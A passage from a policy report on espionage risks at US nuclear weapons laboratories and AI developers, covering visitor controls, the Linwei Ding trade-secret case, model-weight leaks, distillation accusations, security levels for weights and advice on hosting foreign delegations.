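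The evidence for these incidents varies widely. The tapes behind the wall panel leave no doubt that someone was recording, but in another case a traveler was suspicious only because he found his briefcase locked and never locked it himself. The published descriptions also contain little sign that anyone obtained a secret. When someone opened two travelers' briefcases at a conference, the slides inside were unclassified and the travelers had already presented them. The incident closest to a loss was at an airport, where customs officers confiscated two computers, one of which held information about security vulnerabilities.

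DOE estimated that employees of the four laboratories made about 1,500 trips a year to sensitive countries and 2,300 to others. Over five years that would be 19,000 trips, or about 250 for every reported incident. Both the trip count and the incident count are unreliable. DOE had not maintained its travel database properly, and counterintelligence officials believed that debriefings uncovered only a small part of what went on.

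The officials also told GAO that employees were more likely to become targets abroad than at their own laboratory. This is plausible, because a foreign intelligence service can control the hotel, telephones and interpreters in its own country, but a visitor to Los Alamos cannot. But GAO did not count approaches by visitors at the laboratories, so its figures cannot show how much safer employees are there.

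At the time, only Livermore required counterintelligence officers to approve trips to sensitive countries. One officer refused to let an employee return to a country he had visited repeatedly, because the employee had withheld information at an earlier debriefing. DOE officials later told GAO that all the weapons laboratories now required such a review for foreign travel.

### Suspicious contacts at defense contractors

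A much larger count comes from companies with clearance for classified defense work, which report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In a January 2026 announcement of its latest annual report, DCSA (2026) gave these shares for the most common methods:

| Method | Share of reported attempts |
|---|---|
| Submitting résumés for jobs or academic positions | 28% |
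| Exploiting experts, for example through paid consultations | 21% |
| Exploiting business activities such as partnerships | 16% |
| All other methods | 35% |

Email was the most common channel, at 32 percent. That figure overlaps with the ones in the table, since a résumé can arrive by email. The announcement has no separate share for visits or cyberattacks. If DCSA counts visits as a separate method, they account for at most 16 percent of the reports, because a larger share would have put them among the top three.

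Even an exact figure for visits would not apply to the national laboratories. A defense contractor has little reason to invite foreign scientists for a year of joint research, while DOE's user facilities exist partly for that purpose. Visits could therefore be a major route for collection at the laboratories even if they are a minor one at contractors.

The totals are also easy to misread, because some include every suspicious contact that companies report and others only those that DCSA finds credible. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, an earlier edition of the annual report, gives 6,026 suspicious contact reports for fiscal 2018, from about 13,000 facilities. It counts only reports that DCSA judged at least as likely as not to involve an attempt to get at protected information or compromise an employee. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported nearly 24,000 for fiscal 2021,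 but that figure includes everything the companies sent in, so attempts did not necessarily quadruple in three years. An official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* said the agency receives 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and distills them into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. Those credible reports are the better match for the 6,026, and they suggest no increase.

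### What employees notice and report

Any count of reported attempts depends on what employees notice. A security officer can examine an odd email because it stays in the inbox, but a conversation leaves no record. Suppose foreign services made 100 approaches by email and 100 in conversation, and employees reported 80 of the emails but only 10 of the conversations. Email would make up 89 percent of the reports but only half of the approaches.

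The reports also mostly describe failed collection attempts, because an employee who recognizes an approach and reports it has usually given nothing away. An employee who revealed something may not realize it, or may have good reason to keep quiet. Employees can also leave out a contact, as Wen Ho Lee did in the reports on his trips to Beijing.

Counts also rise where officials look harder. In the 1990s the laboratories mainly reserved face-to-face debriefings for people returning from sensitive countries, so they were more likely to hear about incidents there. DCSA published its 2026 figures alongside a campaign urging employees to report more contacts. If the campaign succeeds, reports will increase even without new activity by foreign services.

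Some reports are false alarms. By the official's figures, DCSA's review screens out about five out of six suspicious contacts. Many people who send a résumé to an aerospace company only want a job there, and reviewers cannot always distinguish them from people acting for a foreign government.

### Theft and lawful transfer

Copying a classified file for a foreign government is theft, but a Chinese postdoctoral researcher who spends three years at Los Alamos on unclassified fluid dynamics, publishes the results and goes home a better scientist has stolen nothing. The laboratory invited the researcher to do that work, and the training was part of the arrangement. Some conduct falls between these cases. Giving away export-controlled designs without a license is illegal even if they are not classified, and a researcher who conceals a foreign salary breaks disclosure rules even if all the research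 is public.

Theft and teaching call for different safeguards. Background checks, escorts and locked doors are meant to prevent theft, but they cannot stop a guest from learning what the host set out to teach. To limit that learning, a laboratory has to admit fewer people or keep them away from certain subjects, and it then loses the work they would have done.

Lawful transfer can still do more damage than espionage. A country might gain more from a hundred well-trained engineers than from one stolen warhead drawing, so a government may reasonably restrict lawful transfer. But that decision is about how much to help a competitor, and the number of engineers trained does not measure how many spies got in.

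### The "Los Alamos Club"

Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identifies at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. Strider acknowledges that the postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars, who made up most of the group, had no access to the laboratory's most sensitive work. At least one of the permanent staff held a Q clearance, which gives access to top secret nuclear weapons data.

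Strider took the idea from a 2017 South China Morning Post article that used the nickname but did not say who belonged to the club or how many members it had. Its analysts searched public sources, many of them in Chinese, for people who had been at Los Alamos and traced what they did next. They found that at least 90 of the 113 former staff and postdocs had joined Chinese government talent programs. Thirteen of the 15 permanent staff were in the Thousand Talents Program, which paid recruits about $155,000 plus a research subsidy of $465,000 to $775,000.

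The link to weapons is narrower. At least seven of the returnees had ties to the Chinese academy that designs nuclear weapons, and at least 13 worked for defense organizations or took part in research they sponsored. The two groups may overlap, so together they come to between 13 and 20 people, or 8 to 12 percent of the total. Strider presents these as minimum figures, and it describes several careers in detail:

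- Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. He later directed a laboratory at Peking University that, according to Strider, played a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle. As president of a university in Shenzhen, he also recruited other Los Alamos alumni.
- He Guowei, a visiting scholar from 1997 to 2000, went on to lead a team in Beijing that built computer models for predicting the turbulence a submarine makes, which helps designers make submarines quieter.
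- Zhao Yusheng, the staff member with the Q clearance, led a project in 2004 and 2005 on superhard noses for warheads that penetrate deep into the earth. He joined the Thousand Talents Program in 2016 and moved to Chen's university.

The most troubling case is that of He Duanwei, one of Zhao's postdocs, who filed a defense patent for a penetrating warhead in 2007, after returning to China. Strider infers that he "likely leveraged or replicated" research from Los Alamos. This is believable because the two subjects are similar, but the dates are uncertain. He Duanwei was a postdoc from 2000 to 2003, which would mean he left before Zhao's warhead project began. Strider found only "some information" that he stayed until 2005. Zhao had also written about the military promise of superhard materials in a Los Alamos journal in 2004. The patent could therefore be based on protected information, general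 skill in making hard materials, or published work.

Strider states that it does not suggest anyone named in the report did anything illegal. The company sells protection against the threat it describes, so it has little incentive to find that the threat is small. It told Federal News Network that it collects and processes such data for its customers, and its promotional page, *Los Alamos to the PRC*, presents the findings with advice on "How You Can Protect Your Organization." This commercial interest does not make the count wrong, and much of the count rests on public records that others can check.

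The report's main weakness is that it does not give the number of Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States, so nobody can calculate what share went back. The 162 returnees, an average of fewer than five a year, could be most of the Chinese scientists who came or a small minority.

Strider also does not estimate what these people would have achieved without Los Alamos. The laboratory and the talent programs both select able scientists, who tend to do well wherever they train. Chen won one of the laboratory's most competitive fellowships, then was a professor at Johns Hopkins University before settling at Peking University in 2005. He Guowei worked at a French national research center before Los Alamos and at an institute connected with NASA afterwards. It is hard to say which of these places taught him what he later used on submarines.

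A fairer test would follow the Chinese applicants whom Los Alamos narrowly turned down. If they went on to do defense research in China as often and as well as the returnees, the laboratory's contribution was probably small. A full account would also include what the United States gained. Zhao spent 18 years at Los Alamos and brought in at least 28 federal grants, some for American weapons research.

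Politicians tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the number. An October 2022 letter from the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022) said the 162 had returned "to support the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) in various research programs. Strider had written only that they supported domestic research and development.

### How a House committee counted joint papers

In its December 2025 report, *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China counted about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved Chinese partners. About 2,200 of them had a partner in what the committee called China's "defense research and industrial base." The committee used Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, along with federal award records and Chinese-language sources on the partners.

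The committee assigned these links mainly by looking at where the Chinese coauthors worked. Its definition covered the following:

- any part of the Chinese military, and the police and intelligence services;
- state-owned defense companies and laboratories with an official defense designation;
- the "Seven Sons of National Defense," a group of universities with a mission to support military research, and a similar group that serves the arms industry;
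- any university that China's defense science agency helps to run.

The last item brings in large universities that also do much civilian research. A chemist at one of them counts as a defense partner even if the joint paper's subject has no military use. The committee considers the Seven Sons among the riskiest partners and found just over 150 papers with them, about 7 percent of the 2,200.

The committee also used a broad definition of DOE support. A paper could qualify because its authors had used a DOE instrument, such as an X-ray source, and thanked the laboratory for it. Authors often thank a laboratory by citing the contract under which an outside organization runs the whole site. The committee's figure of more than $6 billion in related awards therefore includes contracts that pay for buildings, staff and unrelated research, so it doesn't measure what taxpayers spent on the papers.

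Interpreting the 50 percent requires knowing how much Chinese research in the same fields comes from institutions that meet the definition. If those institutions produce half of China's work in physics and materials science, American scientists who ignored defense ties when choosing partners would produce the same share. The House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025) summarizes the committee's parallel study of the Defense Department, which found about 800 such papers out of 1,400. That similar share may reflect how much of Chinese science the definition covers.

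Individual cases in the report are more worrying than the total. According to the House Select Committee on China, a professor at Stanford and SLAC, a DOE laboratory, held a position at a subsidiary of China's nuclear weapons academy at the same time. Another American professor, who had worked on many DOE projects, had a 12-year partnership with a Chinese institution. A Chinese government document credited the partnership with leading China to new materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment." The document is direct evidence of a military benefit, although officials may exaggerate the importance of a successful project. It is not evidence of theft, because the professor could have provided the help openly.

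The report contains some careless errors. It describes Lawrence Berkeley as one of the three national security laboratories when discussing a former postdoc there who later joined a Chinese defense university. The committee probably confused it with Lawrence Livermore. The committee also wrote that a Chinese news outlet had celebrated the recruitment of more than 160 Los Alamos scientists for "nuclear and weapons development." That number came from Strider, not the news outlet, and Strider tied only a minority of those scientists to weapons.

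### What critics answer

More than 750 faculty members and senior staff at American universities wrote to congressional leaders in October 2025, while Congress was considering a bill to cut off federal research money for such collaborations. They argued that the United States is competing for talent and asked for "very careful and targeted measures" to manage the risk, according to AP's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*. University associations say that disclosure forms and export-control offices already manage the risk and that violations are rare. Some DOE officials say research should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled.

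DOE acknowledges the danger. Ison (2026), in *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison*, told the committee on the department's behalf that adversaries pose a "tangible threat." The committee reported that DOE executives had defended the presence of Chinese researchers by arguing that the researchers would see how advanced the laboratories were and tell colleagues at home, and that China would then give up trying to compete. If that paraphrase is fair, the argument is poor, because a scientist who sees an advanced laboratory also learns how to build one.

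The committee replied to the universities that researchers fill in the disclosure forms themselves and that hardly anyone verifies them. It also found that DOE did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had set conditions to reduce a risk, so a researcher could take on a new partner midway through a grant without review. This criticism is sound whatever the correct number of papers is. In October 2026 the committee released more than 700 pages of investigative records from the National Science Foundation, another research funder. The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act* describes them as covering undisclosed foreign jobs, pay and talent programs. Unlike a list of coauthors, such records show that some researchers broke the rules.

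A better source on the laboratories may exist, but it is classified. According to the House Select Committee on China, a federally funded research center interviewed laboratory scientists, surveyed sites and wrote an unclassified report on serious security failures. DOE's intelligence director at the time then classified the report, and the committee accuses him of burying it. A detailed list of weaknesses could legitimately be secret, but without the report outsiders must rely on much less direct evidence.

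The critics' best point is that banning joint papers would not keep the results from China's weapons designers, who can read any published paper. The committee's best answer is that research partners get things that readers do not, such as training, unpublished methods and the use of advanced equipment. It says that DOE-funded researchers have given people with Chinese defense ties access to the department's computing resources. US researchers also gain when a Chinese coauthor contributes an idea or a sample. A more useful count would include only papers whose Chinese authors had worked at a DOE laboratory or used its equipment, not those whose authors had only exchanged data and drafts.

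## What has been taken from AI developers, and how

GAO and DOE's inspector general have examined visitor files at the national laboratories since the 1980s, but nobody has published a comparable audit of AI developers. Evidence of what these developers have lost comes from one criminal trial, several lawsuits, press reports and the companies' own accusations. In these accounts, the secrets left through an employee, a computer network, or an outsider the company had trusted with a copy. No public case appears to involve a visitor or a delegation.

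### What a developer has to protect

A developer's most valuable single asset is usually a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers and government institutes also hold other secrets, and a guest could learn many of them without touching a computer:

| Asset | Can it be lost in conversation? | By sight? | By copying files? |
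|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | No | Yes, and in practice only this way |
| Training methods | Yes, the main ideas | Partly, from a whiteboard or screen | Yes, including the code |
| Unreleased results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip and data-center details | Yes, in outline | Partly, from equipment and room layouts | Yes, including full designs |
| Security arrangements | Yes | Yes, from doors, badges and cameras | Yes |
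| Evaluation findings | Yes, the conclusions | Yes, from a slide or report | Yes, including test questions and transcripts |
| Staff identities and roles | Yes | Yes, from name badges and introductions | Yes, a whole directory |

Weights are an exception because there are too many for a guest to overhear or memorize. Reading out the 100 billion weights of a model nonstop, at one per second, would take about 3,170 years. At two bytes each, the same weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A guest could find out where the company stores them and which employees can access them, and pass that on to someone who steals them later.

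Training methods are much easier to give away. If a researcher mentions that a promising technique stopped working on larger models, a competitor can skip an expensive experiment. The intelligence analysts who assessed China's nuclear espionage in 1999 said that American information had similarly helped Chinese designers avoid unpromising approaches. The value of a hint depends on whether the listener has the chips and engineers to use it.

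A government institute that tests models also holds companies' secrets. Its staff may know about a weakness in a company's safeguards before the company has fixed it, and one sentence can be enough to describe it.

Under American export law, people can release controlled technology by talking about it or letting someone inspect it, according to the *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), a Department of Commerce order that binds the department's own staff. If the recipient is a foreigner in the United States, the law "deems" the release an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a foreign guest in California may therefore need a license. But many exports need no license, and the rule does not apply to foreigners with American green cards.

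### The Google engineer

The best-documented case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who moved to the United States in 2010 to study. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021.

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The list does not mention model weights. Ding took information about how to build the machine that trains a model, but he could not have run a Google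 model with it.

Around June 2022, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the Department of Justice, he told investors he could adapt Google's designs to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

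Google's door records would have been little help in tracing Ding. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used his badge several times to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A badge log shows only where a badge has been, and visitor records at the national laboratories have the same limitation.

The prosecution was less successful than its first headlines suggested:

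- **March 2024.** A grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, as the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* recounts.
- **February 2025.** A new indictment raised the total to 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage.
- **January 2026.** A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 after an 11-day trial. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.
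- **August 2026.** Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions stood.
- **September 2026.** Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

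The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his remaining convictions. His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

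Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved that, when Ding uploaded the files, he "knew or intended" that the Chinese government would benefit. Some of the most striking evidence of such an intention dates from after he stopped uploading in spring 2023. Late that year, he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. The evidence fits Ding having stolen the files to start a business and looked for state support later, though he may have had the government in mind all along.

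It is also unclear what anyone in China gained. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies, saying Zhisuan had taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. One of the four, the startup investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Zhisuan. In response to the sanctions, China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The State Department did not have to prove its case to a jury, so its sanctions are weaker evidence than the convictions.

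Ding's case resembles Wen Ho Lee's at Los Alamos. Both men used access their employer had given them, copied files over a long period, and received far lighter sentences than they could have faced under the original charges. Stricter rules for foreigners might not have stopped Ding either. He had a green card before the first upload, and the ban at the weapons laboratories, the proposed GATE Act and the export rule on conversations all exempt permanent residents.

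### Lawsuits, intrusions and leaked weights

Trade-secret suits between AI companies also center on employees who change jobs. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but let xAI amend it. The suits show what a company fears losing when its staff leave, but allegations are much weaker evidence than a jury's verdict.

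The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A guest might have heard such discussions over lunch, but because employees had typed them, someone could steal many at once from far away.

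Model weights have also leaked through people the developer had chosen to trust. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its older models. Neither model was its developer's most closely guarded system. The leaks still matter for how developers work with outside researchers and government testers, because weights can leak from any organization that receives a copy.

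### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. Developers often distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

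Only Anthropic can see its full account records, and it competes with the companies it accused. It has also campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the accusation supports its case for them. The figures may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them or tell how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. If the accusations are accurate, the companies acquired a useful imitation of a guarded product over the internet, and restricting who could enter the building would have made no difference.

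No visitors appear in the public cases, but as at the national laboratories, this is only weak reassurance. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a loss, and unlike DOE, they have no duty to record each foreign visitor.

### Security levels for model weights

Many developers and officials now discuss the protection of weights in terms that come from the research organization RAND. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways of attacking a developer, including bribing staff and entering a site without permission. They estimated how likely different kinds of attackers were to succeed with each and then proposed five security levels, defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

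| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal organizations and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and running programs to guard against disloyal insiders. They thought the fifth level would take years to reach and require help from governments.

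The scale gives a specific meaning to a vague promise of "strong security", but it covers only the weights. A company could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service and still accidentally reveal its training methods in a meeting. The levels also barely apply to the staff of a government institute, who may know about a model's weaknesses without having its weights.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND-style security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, up to the fourth level for the most serious. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its new model, Claude Opus 4. The weights are large, so one measure slows their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. But in its policy Anthropic did not commit to stopping sophisticated insiders or state-backed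 programs that target the company specifically, which are the most likely sources of a serious espionage attempt.

Outside assessments have been more pessimistic but harder to verify. In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that American AI data centers were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. They relied heavily on interviews, many with unnamed sources. Firmer, though narrower, evidence from Ding's trial established that an engineer at one of the world's largest technology companies could upload confidential files for about a year and still have them when he resigned.

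### Rules for foreign nationals at government AI institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The department's general order on foreign access, issued in June 2021, therefore applies to foreign visitors to the center.

The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management* explains how the order works. It sorts foreigners by how long they have access:

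| | Visitor | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Time in any 12 months | 14 days or fewer | 15 days or more |
| Notice before arrival | At least 24 hours | At least 30 days |
| Main control | Continuous escort or observation | Review by a senior official and the security office |

The total includes time spent in the building, on the department's non-public computer systems and in its non-public activities. A researcher who comes for ten days and then works remotely for another week therefore becomes a guest.

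Hosts must keep foreign visitors and guests away from information that is classified, proprietary or otherwise not for release, and stop unauthorized photography and recording near it. Before a guest arrives, the host must also tell colleagues why the guest is coming, for how long, and what the guest may see. Auditors had found hosts at some DOE laboratories who did not know the security plan for their own visitor. Briefing the whole team is a sensible response, but it depends on hosts complying.

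With only a day's notice, security staff have little time to learn about a short-term visitor, so the department relies on the escort. DOE, by contrast, advises hosts to apply at least 45 days ahead if a visitor needs a background check.

The Department of Commerce order exempts ambassadors, vice-ministers and more senior officials when they come for high-level policy talks, but not the staff who accompany them or the teams who prepare the visit. This is a good distinction, because a minister's technical adviser is more likely than the minister to understand a stray remark about how a model was trained.

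NIST has an additional review for associates, its term for outside researchers who work with its staff. GAO's *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023) reports that NIST worked with an average of about 800 foreign associates a year after 2013, across all its fields of research. Since January 2020, a security team has reviewed each one before acceptance and every year afterwards. NIST does not accept citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they have green cards.

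The team rated only ten applicants as medium or high risk in fiscal years 2020 to 2022. This could mean that few risky people applied or that the review missed some. GAO's main criticism was that NIST required only foreign associates to disclose their research funding and any part in a foreign talent program. American associates had to disclose only their employers and other affiliations. NIST agreed to address this gap.

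In November 2025 NIST published a more detailed method for such reviews, *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025). It covers foreign travel, joint projects, requests for NIST's services and research funding as well as associates. Including travel makes sense, since Peter Lee gave away secrets on trips to China. The framework is advisory, and companies and universities can also adopt it.

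A few months later, NIST's rules for foreign researchers became unclear. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that managers had told staff about a retroactive three-year limit on foreign researchers, with the first reviews due in late March for people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Scientists said they had seen nothing in writing. On 6 March NIST's acting director wrote to researchers that there was no ban on any country and no time limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). But NIST had already shortened some researchers' agreements and had not restored the original dates. One source knew several foreign researchers who were leaving anyway. The acting director added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so they may change again.

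The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, does not appear to have published comparable rules for foreign visitors. Its job advertisements have required basic government vetting and stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, with higher clearance for some posts, but these conditions do not apply to delegations visiting for a day. British civil service rules also open many posts to Irish and Commonwealth citizens, so a Canadian or Indian researcher may join the institute's staff and have the same access to its secrets as other employees.

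## Hosting a foreign delegation at an AI developer or institute

Members of an official delegation openly work for another government, unlike most of the laboratories' foreign visitors. They stay for days instead of months, and the host can decide in advance almost everything they will see. The laboratory record is useful for planning such a visit, but the argument over background checks matters less here than it did at Los Alamos.

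### Official contacts since 2023

American developers have worked most closely with Britain, an ally. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had also given the British testers non-public details of its safeguards so they could look for ways around them. The testers learned more than a delegation on a tour would, but they are specialists who work with the companies for months, so they resemble the laboratories' long-term assignees more than their short-term visitors.

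Government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member of the group. For a first joint test, the institutes chose Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, so no company had to give foreign officials access to confidential information.

Contacts with China have mostly taken place at conferences or on neutral ground. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had joined two unpublicized meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. A Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. No public account appears to describe officials of a rival state visiting an American developer to watch a safety test.

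Developers have recently promised to admit other outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The pledges cover independent evaluators, not foreign governments, but anyone who works inside a company for months gains the trust of its staff, as an assignee does, and should go through a fuller check than a guest.

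### Does the US-China dialogue foresee visits?

The American and Chinese governments resumed talks on AI in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described a meeting held by 24 September as their first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* summarizes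 a similar account from China's foreign ministry.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly mentioned visits to AI developers or institutes. The closest thing to a basis for them is a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials can exchange best practices on paper or in a hotel conference room. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days after the speech. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the AI result Bessent publicized was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor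 compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not technical cooperation. One, the consultant Paul Triolo, thought the system would need technical staff, who might work through existing safety institutes. If the two countries' staff ever visit each other, a government institute would be a more natural host than a company.

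### What laboratories have and developers lack

The weapons laboratories had four kinds of protection that a private developer has only in part, plus access to government files on their visitors:

| | Weapons laboratory | Private AI developer | Government AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on secrets | Classification, with criminal penalties | Trade-secret law, contracts and some export rules | Federal secrecy rules and agreements with companies |
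| Staff | Security clearances for those who know weapons secrets | Ordinary employment checks, and clearances for some government work | Government vetting |
| Buildings | Guarded zones for classified work | Badge doors and whatever inner zones the company sets up | Government premises with escort rules |
| Counterintelligence | Its own officers, who refer cases to the FBI | Corporate security staff, who can call the FBI | The parent department's security office |
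| Checks on visitors | FBI and intelligence files | Public lists and commercial data | Government channels, if the rules call for them |

The largest difference between the national laboratories and AI developers is legal. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, and a laboratory director cannot choose to share it. No such law covers AI, so a company's executives may tell a delegation whatever they like unless export rules or a government contract apply. A company that reveals a trade secret without a confidentiality agreement may lose legal protection for that secret, and an agreement signed by foreign officials would be hard to enforce against their government.

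Some developers do classified work for the US government and use security-cleared staff and guarded rooms for it. Those arrangements protect the government's secrets but do not necessarily cover the developers' own training methods.

The U.S. Code gives private companies no way to request the background check that DOE uses. It makes the energy secretary and the NNSA's administrator responsible for completing that check. A developer can send the FBI a list of names, but the FBI does not have to share what is in its files. The developer can also search the government's public lists of sanctioned people and organizations, or pay a firm such as Strider to research the delegates' careers.

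Foreign officials need visas, so the US government has a chance to check its records on them before the visit, but the company learns only that the visa was granted. The best solution is for a government agency to sponsor the visit, run the checks and tell the company whom to exclude.

A developer that receives one or two delegations a year can plan each visit in detail, an advantage the three US weapons laboratories lacked. In 1996, according to GAO, they had nearly 7,000 foreign visits and 9.4 staff years of counterintelligence work between them, or about one staff year for every 740 visits. A developer's security staff may still face a conflict that the FBI had noticed at the laboratories, where counterintelligence officers had to divide their loyalties between national security and their employer's research. A security chief will find it hard to object to a visit that the chief executive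 wants.

### Twelve officials for two days

Suppose twelve officials from a rival state spend two days at a developer's offices to see a safety evaluation. In the evaluation, staff test whether a model will help someone break into a computer system.

The company should first write down the purpose of the visit, such as showing how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release. GAO found that Los Alamos and Sandia lacked even generic security plans for foreigners in their controlled areas. A written purpose gives employees a reason to turn down requests that fall outside it. The delegates may still have purposes of their own, such as finding out how far ahead the company is.

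The company should get the delegation's names, employers and dates of birth at least six weeks ahead and refuse late substitutions. People with suspected intelligence ties entered the laboratories because nobody had checked them. Some hosts also avoided the approval process. One met foreign visitors off site after an official told him he might be reprimanded but would keep his clearance. Even a complete list of names will not reveal a delegate who works for an intelligence service but has no record.

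Somebody outside the evaluation team should then approve the subjects for discussion, along with every slide and test question. At the laboratories, hosts decided for themselves what was sensitive and often got it wrong. Safety evaluations are particularly awkward to discuss because the questions that defeat a model's safeguards also show people how to misuse it. The developer could therefore demonstrate the test on an older model, using weaknesses it has already fixed. Delegates will still learn something from what the staff refuse to discuss. If employees answer every question about hacking and none about biology, the delegates may guess that the worrying results are in biology. The best protection is to refuse whole categories of questions, including those with harmless answers.

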